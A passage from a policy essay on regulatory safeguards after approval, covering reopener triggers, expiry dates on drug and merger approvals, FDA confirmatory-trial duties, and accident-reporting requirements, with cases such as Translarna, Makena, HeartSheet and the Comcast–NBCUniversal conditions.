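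Watching many measures also produces false alarms. Suppose the agency tracks 50 independent measures, each with a 2 per cent chance of straying outside its range in a given quarter for no important reason. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If an agency halted the product each time a reopener was triggered, it would interrupt the product in most quarters. It would be better to require the company to explain the event within a few weeks, and perhaps to pause new sign-ups. Automatic shutdowns make more sense for specific triggers clearly linked to serious harm.

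General triggers also depend on where the regulator gets its information. A mobile company could record its network working as planned while an altimeter in an aircraft overhead gave the wrong height. To detect the error, the FCC would need reports from pilots and airlines, who hold no mobile licence requiring them to report.

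## Expiry dates on approvals and on conditions

An expiry clause forces a decision by a set date, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. A regulator that waits for a count of failed satellites or a report from a pilot may wait too long. Who has to ask for the decision depends on whether the approval or one of its conditions is expiring.

### Three things that can lapse

People use the word "sunset" for three kinds of clause. The first ends an approval unless the regulator renews it. The second ends a condition while the approval continues. The third ends the regulator's power, which leaves existing approvals in place with nobody able to supervise them.

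Gersen (2007) observes in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent statutes formally differ only in their defaults, since Congress can extend a temporary statute and repeal a permanent one. The default still matters a great deal, because passing a law is much harder than blocking one. It also matters for approvals if anyone who wants to change it must bring strong evidence. Suppose an agency can end a permanent approval only by showing that the chance the product works is below 30 per cent, and a company can renew an expiring approval only by showing that the chance is above 70 per cent. If the evidence puts the chance at 50 per cent, the permanent approval survives and the expiring one ends.

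| What lapses | Result if nobody acts | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| The approval | The holder must stop | The holder |
| A condition | The holder is free of it | Anyone who wants to keep the condition |
| The regulator's power | The regulator can't intervene | Anyone who wants regulation to continue |

Gersen gives several reasons for deciding in stages. The second decision can draw on better information, and a scare that distorted the first may have faded. A company also has more reason to be honest if it must return to the same officials later. Venture capitalists also decide in stages when they pay a start-up in instalments and keep the option to stop. But Gersen adds that decision-makers may ignore the new information, and that firms may behave differently under a rule they expect to end.

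### Europe's one-year drug approvals

The European Union can approve a medicine for a serious or rare disease, or for a public health emergency, before the company has full clinical data. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) sets four tests for this conditional marketing authorisation. The known benefits must outweigh the risks, the company must be likely to supply the missing data, the medicine must meet an unmet need, and the value of having it immediately must outweigh the risk from incomplete data. The company must then complete specified studies by set dates.

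The authorisation lasts one year. At least six months before it ends, the company must apply for renewal and report on its progress with the studies. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has 90 days to give an opinion, which may include changes to the studies or their deadlines. The European Commission then makes the binding decision. When the company has met all its obligations, it can receive an ordinary authorisation.

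The committee must assess a renewal on the basis that the balance of benefit and risk "is to be confirmed", which puts the burden of persuasion on the company. However, if the company applied on time, the authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides, so even a company with weak evidence can keep selling during the review. The Commission intended this rule to keep medicines from leaving the market except on public health grounds.

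### Translarna

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that gradually destroys muscle, including the muscles used for breathing. Translarna, made by PTC Therapeutics, was meant to help cells read past one type of mutation that stops them making dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. The EU gave it a conditional authorisation on 31 July 2014, based largely on one mid-stage trial.

According to EMA's *Translarna*, the first of the two confirmatory studies failed but suggested that the drug might work better in patients whose walking was already getting worse. In 2016 the committee asked PTC to test this. The second study randomly assigned 360 patients to Translarna or a placebo for 72 weeks. Among the 185 whose walking was in decline, the distance walked in six minutes fell by an average of 82 metres on Translarna and 90 metres on placebo. The difference could easily have arisen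 by chance (p = 0.36).

PTC also had registry data. Patients taking Translarna lost the ability to walk about 3.5 years later than untreated patients in a different registry, according to EMA (2024). But the data on untreated patients came from 2006 to 2016, and the data on treated patients from 2015 to 2022, when physiotherapy and other care were better. The groups also had different mutations, and the analysis may not have accounted properly for steroids, the main existing treatment. The committee decided it couldn't attribute the difference to Translarna.

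On 14 September 2023 the committee recommended against renewal. PTC asked for a re-examination, and in January 2024 the committee reached the same conclusion. The Commission was due to decide next, but in May it sent the opinion back and asked whether the evidence was complete enough to support a conclusion, and whether further real-world data it had received would change the result.

In another company's case, the EU's Court of Justice had meanwhile ruled on conflicts of interest among the EMA's expert advisers. The agency therefore convened a new group of neurologists and restarted the procedure from that stage. The committee recommended non-renewal again on 27 June. PTC requested another re-examination, and the committee gave its fourth negative opinion in October. The Commission ended the authorisation on 28 March 2025.

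The one-year approval had lasted ten years and eight months, including more than 18 months after the first negative opinion. Much of the earlier delay came from the committee's decision in 2016 to ask for another study. That decision was defensible, since the first study had given a specific reason to think some patients might benefit and they had few alternatives. The Commission's request is harder to judge. The Commission had received new information about a fatal disease, and a mistaken refusal could have harmed patients. But the request added about ten months, and the committee didn't change its mind.

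The expiry clause still made a difference, because the committee only had to find that PTC had failed to confirm Translarna's benefit, not prove that the drug was useless. Under an ordinary authorisation, PTC could have argued that an 8-metre difference in the drug's favour was no reason to withdraw it. The regulator would have had to answer that argument, which might still have failed.

### Japan's seven-year limit

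Japan has allowed conditional, time-limited approval of regenerative products, such as cell and gene therapies, since 2014. The company must show that the treatment is acceptably safe, but only that it is likely to work. The approval can last up to seven years, during which public health insurance generally pays for the treatment. Before the approval expires, the company must apply again with data from patients treated after the first approval. The company therefore faces one large decision, rather than the annual decisions a European company would face.

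Terumo's HeartSheet was among the first products approved this way, in September 2015. Doctors took muscle cells from a patient's thigh, grew them into thin sheets and placed the sheets on the failing heart. The main trial had seven patients and no control group. The health ministry set a five-year term, then extended it by three years because Terumo was struggling to enroll enough patients for the follow-up study. In July 2024 the ministry's advisers concluded that the results had not shown the treatment to be effective, and HeartSheet left the market.

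AnGes received a five-year conditional approval in March 2019 for Collategene, a gene therapy meant to grow new blood vessels in patients with leg ulcers caused by poor circulation. The company applied for full approval in 2023, but the follow-up data failed to reproduce the earlier results. It withdrew the application in June 2024, and the conditional approval ended as well.

Both products left the market without any official having to prove them harmful, though HeartSheet's extension shows that a deadline can slip when the evidence is late. An expiry date can force a decision, but it can't improve a poorly designed study. The follow-up studies compared groups of patients whom researchers had not assigned at random. If sicker patients chose one treatment more often, the comparison could make a product look better or worse than it was.

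In 2026 Japan gave seven-year conditional approvals to the first two treatments made from induced pluripotent stem cells, adult cells reprogrammed so they can develop into other types. Sumitomo Pharma's Amchepry replaces lost nerve cells in people with Parkinson's disease, and Cuorips' ReHeart is a patch of heart muscle cells for severe heart failure. Each had a main trial with fewer than ten patients. If either treatment fails its second review, doctors will stop giving it to new patients, but those already treated may carry the cells for life. Any duty to monitor these patients should therefore last longer than the approval.

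### Comcast's seven years

American merger approvals often contain the second kind of clause, under which the conditions expire but the approval remains. In January 2011 the FCC and the Justice Department allowed Comcast, the country's largest cable company, to take control of NBCUniversal, which owned a television network, a film studio and many cable channels. The agencies worried that Comcast would withhold programmes from competitors, especially new online video services, or interfere with those services' traffic on its broadband network.

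For seven years, Comcast had to offer NBCUniversal programmes to qualifying online services and accept arbitration if the two sides couldn't agree on terms. It also had to follow the FCC's open-internet rules, which restricted blocking and discrimination, even if a court struck them down. When a court struck down most of the rules in January 2014, Comcast still had to follow them. For three years, it had to sell broadband without a television package for $49.95 a month.

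The FCC enforced some of these terms. In 2012 it investigated whether Comcast was advertising the $49.95 service enough. Comcast paid $800,000 and agreed to offer the service for another year. Bloomberg complained in June 2011 that Comcast was violating another condition by keeping Bloomberg's business channel apart from other news channels. FCC staff sided with Bloomberg in May 2012, and the full Commission upheld the main part of that decision in September 2013. By then the dispute had lasted for 27 of the condition's 84 months. A holder can gain from a slow dispute even if it loses, because the condition's expiry date stays the same.

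The FCC's conditions ended in January 2018, and the Justice Department's parallel settlement ended that September. A trade association for small cable operators had asked the department for longer protection, but the department let the settlement expire, though it told Comcast it would keep watching. Any rival that wanted the old protections back had to persuade officials to open a new case under general antitrust law.

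No dramatic change followed. The settlement had also kept Comcast from influencing the management of Hulu, a streaming service it partly owned. Comcast gave up control of Hulu to Disney in May 2019, eight months after that restriction ended. But a programme supplier could quietly become harder to bargain with, and this would probably not appear in a public record of formal complaints.

### Charter asks to leave early

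In May 2016 the FCC approved Charter's purchase of Time Warner Cable, again with seven-year conditions. Charter could not impose data caps on its broadband customers or charge them by the amount of data they used. It also could not charge large online video companies for connecting directly to its network if they met certain requirements. The FCC feared that Charter would otherwise use these charges to protect its cable television business.

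The order let Charter ask after four years to have these two conditions end after five. Charter did so in June 2020, arguing that online video had become highly competitive, so the conditions no longer served their purpose and put Charter at a disadvantage against broadband companies without them.

That August a federal appeals court struck down the ban on connection charges, along with a requirement to offer discounted service to poor households. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, and several Charter customers had sued, arguing that the conditions raised customers' bills. The FCC, under new leadership since 2017, did not defend the merits of the conditions. The court left the ban on data caps in place because it found the customers had no standing to challenge it.

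Charter withdrew its petition in January 2021, the month that control of the FCC changed again, and the ban ran until May 2023. Charter did not introduce data caps when the ban ended. By then fibre networks and mobile companies were competing for its broadband customers, so caps would have been a risky way to raise revenue. Charter may have been right in 2020 that the ban was no longer necessary, though keeping it did customers little harm.

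A fixed term makes it easier to get a firm's agreement in the first place. In Gersen's arithmetic, a benefit of v every year for ever is worth v/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the present value of one unit received next year. The same sum gives the cost of a permanent condition to its holder. A condition that lasts n years costs only this fraction of it:

1 − δⁿ

If δ is 0.95, a seven-year ban costs Charter about 30 per cent as much as a permanent one. But if a condition requires a firm to build something or change how it operates, the firm may do as little as possible until the condition expires. Citigroup's two-year divestiture deadline had a similar weakness, because the company could bet that Congress would change the law first.

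### When the power itself has a date

In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack, but only for three years. Congress renewed the programme several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, but one senator objected to quick passage and the power lapsed. The department could no longer require some 3,200 high-risk sites to follow their security plans.

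The rules for commercial spaceflight reverse this default, because the clause that expires is a ban on regulation. The FAA licenses launches to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft. In December 2004 Congress barred it for eight years from issuing general safety rules to protect the people on board. Passengers sign a document acknowledging the risks. Supporters wanted companies to try different designs while the government knew too little to choose among them. If someone aboard dies or is seriously injured, or narrowly escapes either, the FAA can still restrict the design feature or practice responsible.

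If Congress does nothing, the ban ends and the FAA gains the power to write rules. The industry therefore has to win a vote each time the ban is due to expire, and so far it always has. Congress extended the ban to 2015, then to 2023, then by a few months at a time, and in 2024 to 1 January 2028. Most of these extensions were short passages in large aviation or budget bills, so they took up little of Congress's time.

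In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing one of its two pilots. The next year Congress nonetheless extended the ban on passenger safety rules again, to 2023. This may have been reasonable, because few people were flying and companies were using very different vehicles. But Congress never said how many flights or what evidence would be enough to end the ban. An expiry date protects against Collingridge's dilemma only if legislators are willing to let the ban expire. By 2028 companies will have spent years building and operating vehicles without such rules, and redesigning those vehicles will cost more than it would have at the start.

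### Does renewal become a habit?

Critics say officials soon renew expiring approvals without much thought. Europe's early record gives them some support. EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a review of the scheme's first ten years, covered 30 medicines, and the EU had not revoked or suspended any. The agency may have chosen the medicines well, but it may also have been reluctant to refuse renewals.

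Later cases show that it can refuse renewal. Blenrep, a myeloma drug made by GSK, received a conditional authorisation in 2020 but later failed a confirmatory trial. The committee recommended against renewal in September 2023, in the same week as its first opinion on Translarna, and the Commission ended the authorisation the following February. GSK later produced good results for Blenrep in combination with other drugs, and the EU approved it again in 2025. A product refused renewal can therefore return with better evidence.

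The record for statutes is also mixed. Gersen describes a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers that Congress renewed despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992, and it substantially rewrote the Superfund programme for cleaning up polluted sites when renewing it in 1986. Half the American states adopted sunset laws after 1976 to review their agencies and regulations. These reviews took officials a great deal of time, and the legal scholar Guido Calabresi thought they had abolished only trivial rules.

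Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argues that temporary laws lack the benefits their supporters promise and harm the political process. Kysar also doubts that expiry dates tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Quandt is more favourable in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which draws on research with a co-author on state sunset laws. Laws that put whole agencies up for review were associated with the most consistent economic gains, though the gains varied considerably between states. Quandt concludes that the threat of expiry must be credible and that renewal must be "an active choice, not an automatic habit".

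The interval between reviews probably matters as much as officials' attitudes. Translarna's second study followed each patient for 72 weeks before comparing the results, so at least one annual renewal was bound to come up before any patient had finished. At such a renewal, the committee can check whether the company is recruiting patients on time, but it has little new evidence about whether the drug works. Officials who renew an approval several times in a row for good reasons may find it harder to refuse later. It would make more sense to set the main expiry date a few months after the study's results are due, and to check progress through short annual reports.

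The EU is moving away from routine renewals for ordinary medicines. Their authorisations have initially lasted five years and, once renewed, have normally been indefinite. Abreu Advogados' *New Rules on the Validity of Marketing Authorisations for Medicinal Products* (2026) explains that the proposed reform would make authorisations indefinite from the start, except where efficacy data are incomplete or there are safety concerns. The EMA expects the change to remove routine renewal cycles, according to Labmate Online's *EMA welcomes agreement to revise pharmaceutical law in European Union*. The EU published the final legislation on 3 December 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028 (EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026)). Ending thousands of renewals for settled approvals should give officials more time to review doubtful ones.

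### People who depend on the product

Expiry can also hurt people who had no part in the company's failure to produce evidence. Boys had taken Translarna for years, and their parents spoke to the EMA's committee several times. When the authorisation ended, patients' access came to depend partly on their country. According to PTC Therapeutics (2025), the Commission said that individual countries could use exceptions in EU law to allow continued use. France stopped paying for the drug under a special scheme on 17 June 2025, less than three months after the authorisation ended (Institut de Myologie's *DMD*, 2025). In Britain, which has its own drug regulator, Translarna remained available through the National Health Service after the EU's decision (Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna*).

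How much these patients lost depends on whether the drug worked. If it did nothing, they lost hope and a familiar routine but no muscle strength. If it had a small benefit that the trial didn't detect, some may lose the ability to walk sooner. The committee couldn't rule that out, but it also couldn't keep approving a drug indefinitely on the chance that two trials had missed a benefit.

The effect of an expiry date also depends on the product. HeartSheet was a one-off treatment, so its expiry interrupted nobody's care. But if the insulin program's approval expired, every user would lose automatic dosing on the same day. The agency would therefore almost certainly renew it, and everyone, including the maker, would know that in advance.

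An expiry clause is more believable if it first closes the product to new users and gives existing ones time to switch. The EMA did something similar with Translarna in January 2024, when it advised doctors not to start new patients on the drug while the authorisation was still in force. A regulator could write this step into the approval, so that new sales stop on the expiry date unless the holder has already won renewal. A delay in renewal would then hurt the company more than its existing customers.

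But a generous transition for existing users would give a company that expects refusal one more reason to grow quickly before its approval expires. The regulator could weaken that incentive by giving the full transition period only to people who were using the product a year before expiry, and by requiring the company to tell later customers that their access might end sooner.

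## Duties to complete studies after approval

Most American drug approvals don't expire, so the FDA can't use an expiry date to make companies return with better evidence, as European and Japanese regulators can. When it approves a drug on early evidence, it relies instead on the company's duty to complete a confirmatory study.

Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can qualify by showing that its drug improves a surrogate measure that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The surrogate is quicker to observe than the outcome patients care about. In cancer, the surrogate is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink, and the outcome is how long they live. The company then sells the drug while it runs a confirmatory study, usually a larger randomised trial. If the study succeeds, the FDA converts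 the approval to a regular one. If the study fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

### Why companies lose interest in finishing

Before approval, a company has a strong reason to finish its trial quickly, because it cannot earn anything from the drug until the trial succeeds. Once the drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry, because a bad result can reduce its income from the drug.

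Let R be the yearly profit from selling the drug under accelerated approval, B the extra yearly profit that a successful trial would bring, and q the chance that the trial will fail. Delaying the result by a year lets a failing drug stay on sale for that year, but postpones the reward for a good one. Delay therefore pays if

qR > (1 − q)B

Suppose R is $100 million, B is $20 million and q is 0.4. On average, a year's delay earns the company $40 million and costs it $12 million. If the drug were not yet on sale, the same delay would cost the company $72 million.

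B is probably small for many cancer drugs. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that prices do not rise when a confirmatory trial finds that patients live longer. The trial also costs money. *From Signal to Certainty*, a 2026 article on lung disease, gives a median cost of about $19 million for trials that support approval, and up to $77.2 million for those with more than 1,000 participants.

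A company that trusts its drug still has a reason to finish the study. If q is only 0.1, a year's delay gains the company $10 million and costs it $18 million. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern consistent with this incentive among 102 cancer approvals that the FDA had converted to regular ones. Conversion took a median of 2.15 years when the trial showed that patients lived longer on the drug and 3.70 years when it did not. Incentives may not explain the whole gap, because a strong effect also shows up sooner in a trial.

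Once a drug is on sale, the study also becomes harder to run, because patients who can get the drug from a doctor have little reason to join a trial and risk receiving a placebo.

### Failed, unfinished and converted

If a study fails, the FDA has its answer and the drug should usually leave the market, but while a study is unfinished, no one knows whether the drug is good or bad. The FDA often converts a drug to regular approval on the basis of another surrogate, such as how long tumours take to start growing again, so conversion does not necessarily prove that patients benefit.

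*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 indications the FDA approved between 2013 and 2017. An indication is one drug for one use, so a drug can count several times. After more than five years, 20 of the 46 had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial, 19 had not, and 7 had no results yet. Only about 10 had left the market (AACR, *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, 2024). Nine had received regular approval without statistically significant evidence of benefit in the medical literature (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, 2025). In a wider group of 48 conversions to regular approval, 29 relied on surrogate measures (Maestro Database's summary of the study).

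Naci and colleagues used a larger sample of 90 cancer indications approved from 2012 to 2020, and checked their status in November 2024.

| Status | Indications | With evidence of longer survival |
|---|---:|---:|
| Converted to regular approval | 51 | 25 |
| Still under accelerated approval | 23 | 2 |
| Withdrawn | 16 | 0 |

Converting an approval without survival evidence can be reasonable, because slower tumour growth may be worth something to a patient and survival results can take many years. But the FDA often hadn't asked the company for better evidence. Skydel, Egilman and colleagues (2022), in *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, examined 38 drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2017. For 23 of them, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure, so the companies could meet their duty without showing that patients lived longer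 or felt better.

The share of studies that run late depends on which ones researchers count. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 review by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covered all 278 applications approved from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 had unfinished trials, and 35 of those 104 had a trial past its original completion date. That is 34 per cent of the applications with unfinished trials and 13 per cent of all applications. Four had trials between five and nearly twelve years late. Neither percentage measures the overall risk of delay, because many of the unfinished trials were not yet due and some completed trials had finished late.

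A study in JAMA Health Forum avoided this problem by following 177 trials and found that 54 per cent missed their due date (RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals). The researchers said that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays" (HCPLive).

RAPS also reported a broader count that looks better. By the end of 2023, companies had completed 76 of the 88 trials they owed after approvals of all kinds between 2016 and 2023. This count doesn't show whether they completed them on time.

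### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011, based on a trial of 463 women. About 37 per cent of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent on placebo. The FDA treated later delivery as a surrogate for healthier babies.

The confirmatory trial had begun in 2009, but it needed about 1,700 women. American doctors were soon prescribing Makena routinely, which made it hard to find women who would accept a placebo. Most of the participants therefore came from other countries, mainly Russia and Ukraine. In March 2019 the company announced that the trial had failed. Eleven per cent of women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent on placebo, and their babies were no healthier.

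The FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal that October. The agency's drug centre formally proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing. At the hearing in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The FDA withdrew the approval on 6 April 2023.

| Step | Months |
|---|---:|
| Approval to failed trial | 97 |
| Failed trial to proposed withdrawal | 19 |
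| Proposal to hearing | 24 |
| Hearing to withdrawal | 6 |

The trial took two-thirds of the twelve years. After it failed, the longest delay was the two-year wait for a three-day hearing.

Dependence on the drug can't explain that wait. A course of Makena lasted about five months at most, so the FDA could have stopped new prescriptions and let existing patients finish. The women in the second trial were at lower risk than those in the first, so the company argued that Makena might still help women at high risk. That might have justified another trial, but it was a weak reason to keep selling the drug in the meantime.

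### The December 2022 reform

While the Makena decision was pending, Congress changed the law in ways that addressed both delays. The FDA may now require a confirmatory study to be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period" afterwards. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency said it would generally expect the company to have started enrolling patients and to have a realistic completion date.

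Companies must also report their progress every six months. Failing to report, or to pursue the study diligently, is now itself a violation, so the FDA can penalize a company without taking the drug away from patients.

Congress replaced the formal hearing on withdrawing an approval with a shorter procedure. The FDA must explain its proposal and take public comments. It must also let the company meet the commissioner or a delegate and file a written appeal. The company can ask for a meeting of outside advisers, but only if they haven't already considered the matter.

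The FDA can generally choose whether to use its new powers, according to an expert quoted in KUNC's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023).

### Has the delay fallen?

Starting the trial before approval seems to help. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, the median time to conversion was 2.78 years when the trial was under way at approval and 5.59 years when it wasn't. But companies chose when to start, and those that started early may have been better organised or more confident in their drugs. A trial with a head start will also finish sooner after approval even if it takes just as long to run. Makena's trial was under way at approval but still needed eight more years.

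It is too soon to know whether the reform has made trials finish faster. The FDA aims for cancer drug trials to finish two to four years after approval (Pink Sheet's *FDA Panel to Consider Strategies for Timely Completion*), so many trials for drugs approved since the reform are not yet due.

Some of the improvement in withdrawals came earlier. AACR reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for cancer drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Part of that fall may be due to when the study ended, because no drug approved in 2017 had been on the market for 9.9 years by then. The time to conversion rose over the same period, from 1.6 to 3.6 years.

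The new withdrawal procedure has been tested at least once, on Pepaxto, a myeloma drug that received accelerated approval in February 2021. Its confirmatory trial soon suggested that patients taking it might die earlier. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023, the company appealed, and the agency issued its final decision in February 2024. The process took under eight months, compared with 30 for Makena. However, the company had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021, so it had much less to gain from delay.

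A withdrawal can be faster still when the company agrees. Zepzelca, a lung cancer drug, received accelerated approval in June 2020. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes its confirmatory trial, in which patients on Zepzelca alone lived a median of 8.7 months and those on standard chemotherapy lived 10.7. The company, Jazz, announced the failure on 12 June 2026, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September. Jazz could cooperate more easily because Zepzelca kept its approval for another use. But the result came six years after the approval, and in the meantime patients received a drug that did not help them live longer than chemotherapy would have.

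The reform also does not cover studies required under ordinary approvals. The FDA approved Tavneos, for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 and required a safety study of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the study had enrolled 21 by late 2025. Meanwhile the FDA identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the risks the study was meant to measure. In April 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw the approval. Hilzenrath also found that hundreds of required studies of drugs and devices were behind schedule.

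### What patients gain from early approval

Some patients live longer because they don't have to wait for the confirmatory trial. Naci and colleagues combined trial results with records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, to estimate how much longer patients lived. About 178,700 people received one of the 90 cancer treatments before the FDA converted or withdrew its approval, or before the end of 2020. Together they gained about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of roughly five months each.

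Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of the gains. About 17 per cent of patients received a drug for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew, and for four indications patients seem to have lived less long on average. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. That cost was $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

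These estimates could be too high, because the model counted any survival advantage, even one that could have arisen by chance, and left out harm from side effects. They could also be too low, because the model stopped counting in 2022, when some patients still had years to live, and covered only people on Medicare. An industry-funded study estimated a gain of 263,000 years for the whole country, but left out 47 per cent of the eligible approvals.

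Nobody could have known in advance that those three approvals would do so much good. If the FDA had waited for every confirmatory trial, it would have avoided the useless drugs but also delayed the best ones. Regulators running a programme like this should therefore expect to withdraw some approvals. Patients' losses from slow trials are different, because keeping an ineffective drug on sale longer brings them no benefit. In breast cancer, conversion or withdrawal took an average of 36 months for indications without a survival benefit and 16 months for those with one.

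### Selling to some patients first

The chance to sell a drug early can also give a company reason to run a trial it would otherwise skip. Xu, Lopomo, Ridley and Sun modeled how much of this incentive a regulator should offer. They assume the regulator knows as much as the company about how well the drug is likely to work, but not what the confirmatory trial will cost. The regulator may not know this because a company developing several drugs at once can hide the cost of one trial, and a new type of drug has no predecessor to compare it with.

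The regulator makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the company agrees to run the trial, it may sell the drug to a share *a* of patients in the meantime. Let P be the chance of final approval and c the cost of the trial, and measure profit so that early sales to every patient would earn 1. The company accepts if

a + P(λ₀ + λ₁a) ≥ c

Here λ₀ is the later profit from an approved drug that had no early sales, and λ₁ is how much full early sales add to that profit by giving doctors and patients time to learn about the drug.

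For example, let P = 0.4, λ₀ = 2 and λ₁ = 1, and suppose the regulator thinks the trial's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. The drug will probably fail, so giving it to every patient before the trial causes a net loss of 0.5 to the public. If the drug succeeds, each unit of later sales is worth 0.5.

| Share of patients allowed early | Company's expected profit before trial costs | Chance it runs the trial | Public benefit if it does | Expected public benefit |
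|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.8 | 15% | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| Half | 1.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| All | 2.2 | 85% | 0.10 | 0.085 |

Allowing early sales to half the patients is the best of these offers. With no early sales, the company usually abandons the drug. With unrestricted sales, it usually runs the trial, but too many people take a drug that will probably fail. If the drug looked more promising, unrestricted sales would be best.

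The regulator can also promise in advance to accept a somewhat weaker final result, which the economists call leniency. When they fitted the model to real drugs, one typical case was worth $187 million to the public with neither leniency nor early sales, $231 million with leniency alone, and $270 million with early sales alone. Adding leniency to early sales made almost no difference.

The result assumes that the regulator can hold sales to the chosen share, although doctors often prescribe outside the label. It also assumes that the regulator keeps its promises and ends sales at once if the trial fails. Most importantly, it assumes that a company that accepts the offer always finishes its trial on time. The model can therefore help a regulator get a trial started, but it does not account for a company's temptation to drag the trial out.

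Small early sales can lead a company to abandon a required trial, as may have happened with Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in June 2021, despite strong objections from its own advisers. In April 2022 Medicare decided to pay for it only for patients in randomised trials, which closed off most of the market. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial. The model would predict this, but Biogen also had a share in a newer Alzheimer's drug with better evidence, so it had less reason to continue regardless of Aduhelm's sales.

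### Newer proposals

Xu and colleagues want Congress to let the FDA approve less promising drugs conditionally, for a limited group of patients. In an earlier version of the paper, *Optimal Conditional Drug Approval* (2024), Lopomo, Ridley and colleagues suggested limiting sales through narrower indications or less generous insurance. They added that a drug that narrowly misses the usual standard may not need a large share of the market, since its maker will probably test it anyway.

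Other proposals would add an expiry date. The Promising Pathway Act, which senators have introduced in several versions since 2020, would allow provisional approvals for two years at a time for drugs against deadly diseases, with patients tracked through a registry. The FDA has had a similar power over certain veterinary drugs since 2004. It can approve them conditionally if they are safe and can reasonably be expected to work, but the company must renew the approval every year and prove effectiveness within five years. An expiry date would have kept Makena's maker from benefiting from the wait for a hearing. However, registry data are a poor substitute for a randomised trial.

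In November 2025 two senior FDA officials proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments tailored to a patient's own mutation. After successfully treating several patients in a row, a company could win approval and then collect evidence on whether the benefit lasts. No conventional trial is possible when each treatment is different, so regulators would have to rely much more on the evidence collected after approval.

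Stricter duties could also push companies toward other approval routes. Most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogates, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. A company that can get regular approval based on a surrogate has no reason to accept a duty to confirm the result.

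Naci and colleagues suggest that Medicare pay less for a drug until its maker has shown a clinical benefit. In the earlier example, suppose this cut yearly profit before confirmation from $100 million to $50 million, and a successful trial then raised it by $70 million. A year's delay would gain the company $20 million but cost it $42 million, so it would want to finish the trial. But lower early profits could also stop some companies from starting a trial, as the model predicts. Medicare might avoid part of this problem by setting aside the money it withholds and paying it to the company if the trial succeeds on time.

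## Duties to report accidents and problems

Individual cases can point to harm long before a required study finishes, as happened with the drug Tavneos. They can also reveal problems nobody thought to study. But someone has to notice the problem, connect it with the product and tell the regulator, and the firm that knows most about the problem often has the most to lose by reporting it.

### What a reporting duty has to settle

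The insulin program's licence should require the maker to report an event that an outsider could recognise, such as any hospital admission for low blood sugar within a day of an automatic dose. If it required reports of "serious incidents" instead, the maker and the agency would soon disagree about which incidents were serious. The duty to report shouldn't depend on whether the program caused the admission, because the maker could honestly say that it hadn't, as the patients' own doctors would have.

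The deadline for a report should depend on how fast the harm spreads and how soon the agency could respond. If the time allowed is counted from when the maker confirms the cause, a slow investigation postpones the report.

The agency also has to choose what evidence to ask for. A summary is quick to read but contains only what the maker chose to include, whereas a dose log lets the agency's engineers draw their own conclusions. Someone other than the maker should be able to check the report, and the maker should expect to lose more by hiding a problem than by reporting it. Newer laws on AI incidents involve the same choices.

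A regulator can also collect data itself by inspecting the firm, searching hospital records or reading the pumps' logs. This takes more staff, and the regulator may find only what it looks for, but it relies much less on the holder's honesty.

### The federal crash order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency, ordered companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or cars with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive. NHTSA doesn't approve cars before sale, so it depends heavily on learning about defects afterwards. Its older reporting rules were little help; NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that companies filed those reports quarterly, did not identify cars with automated systems, and could leave out a death unless someone had alleged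 a defect.

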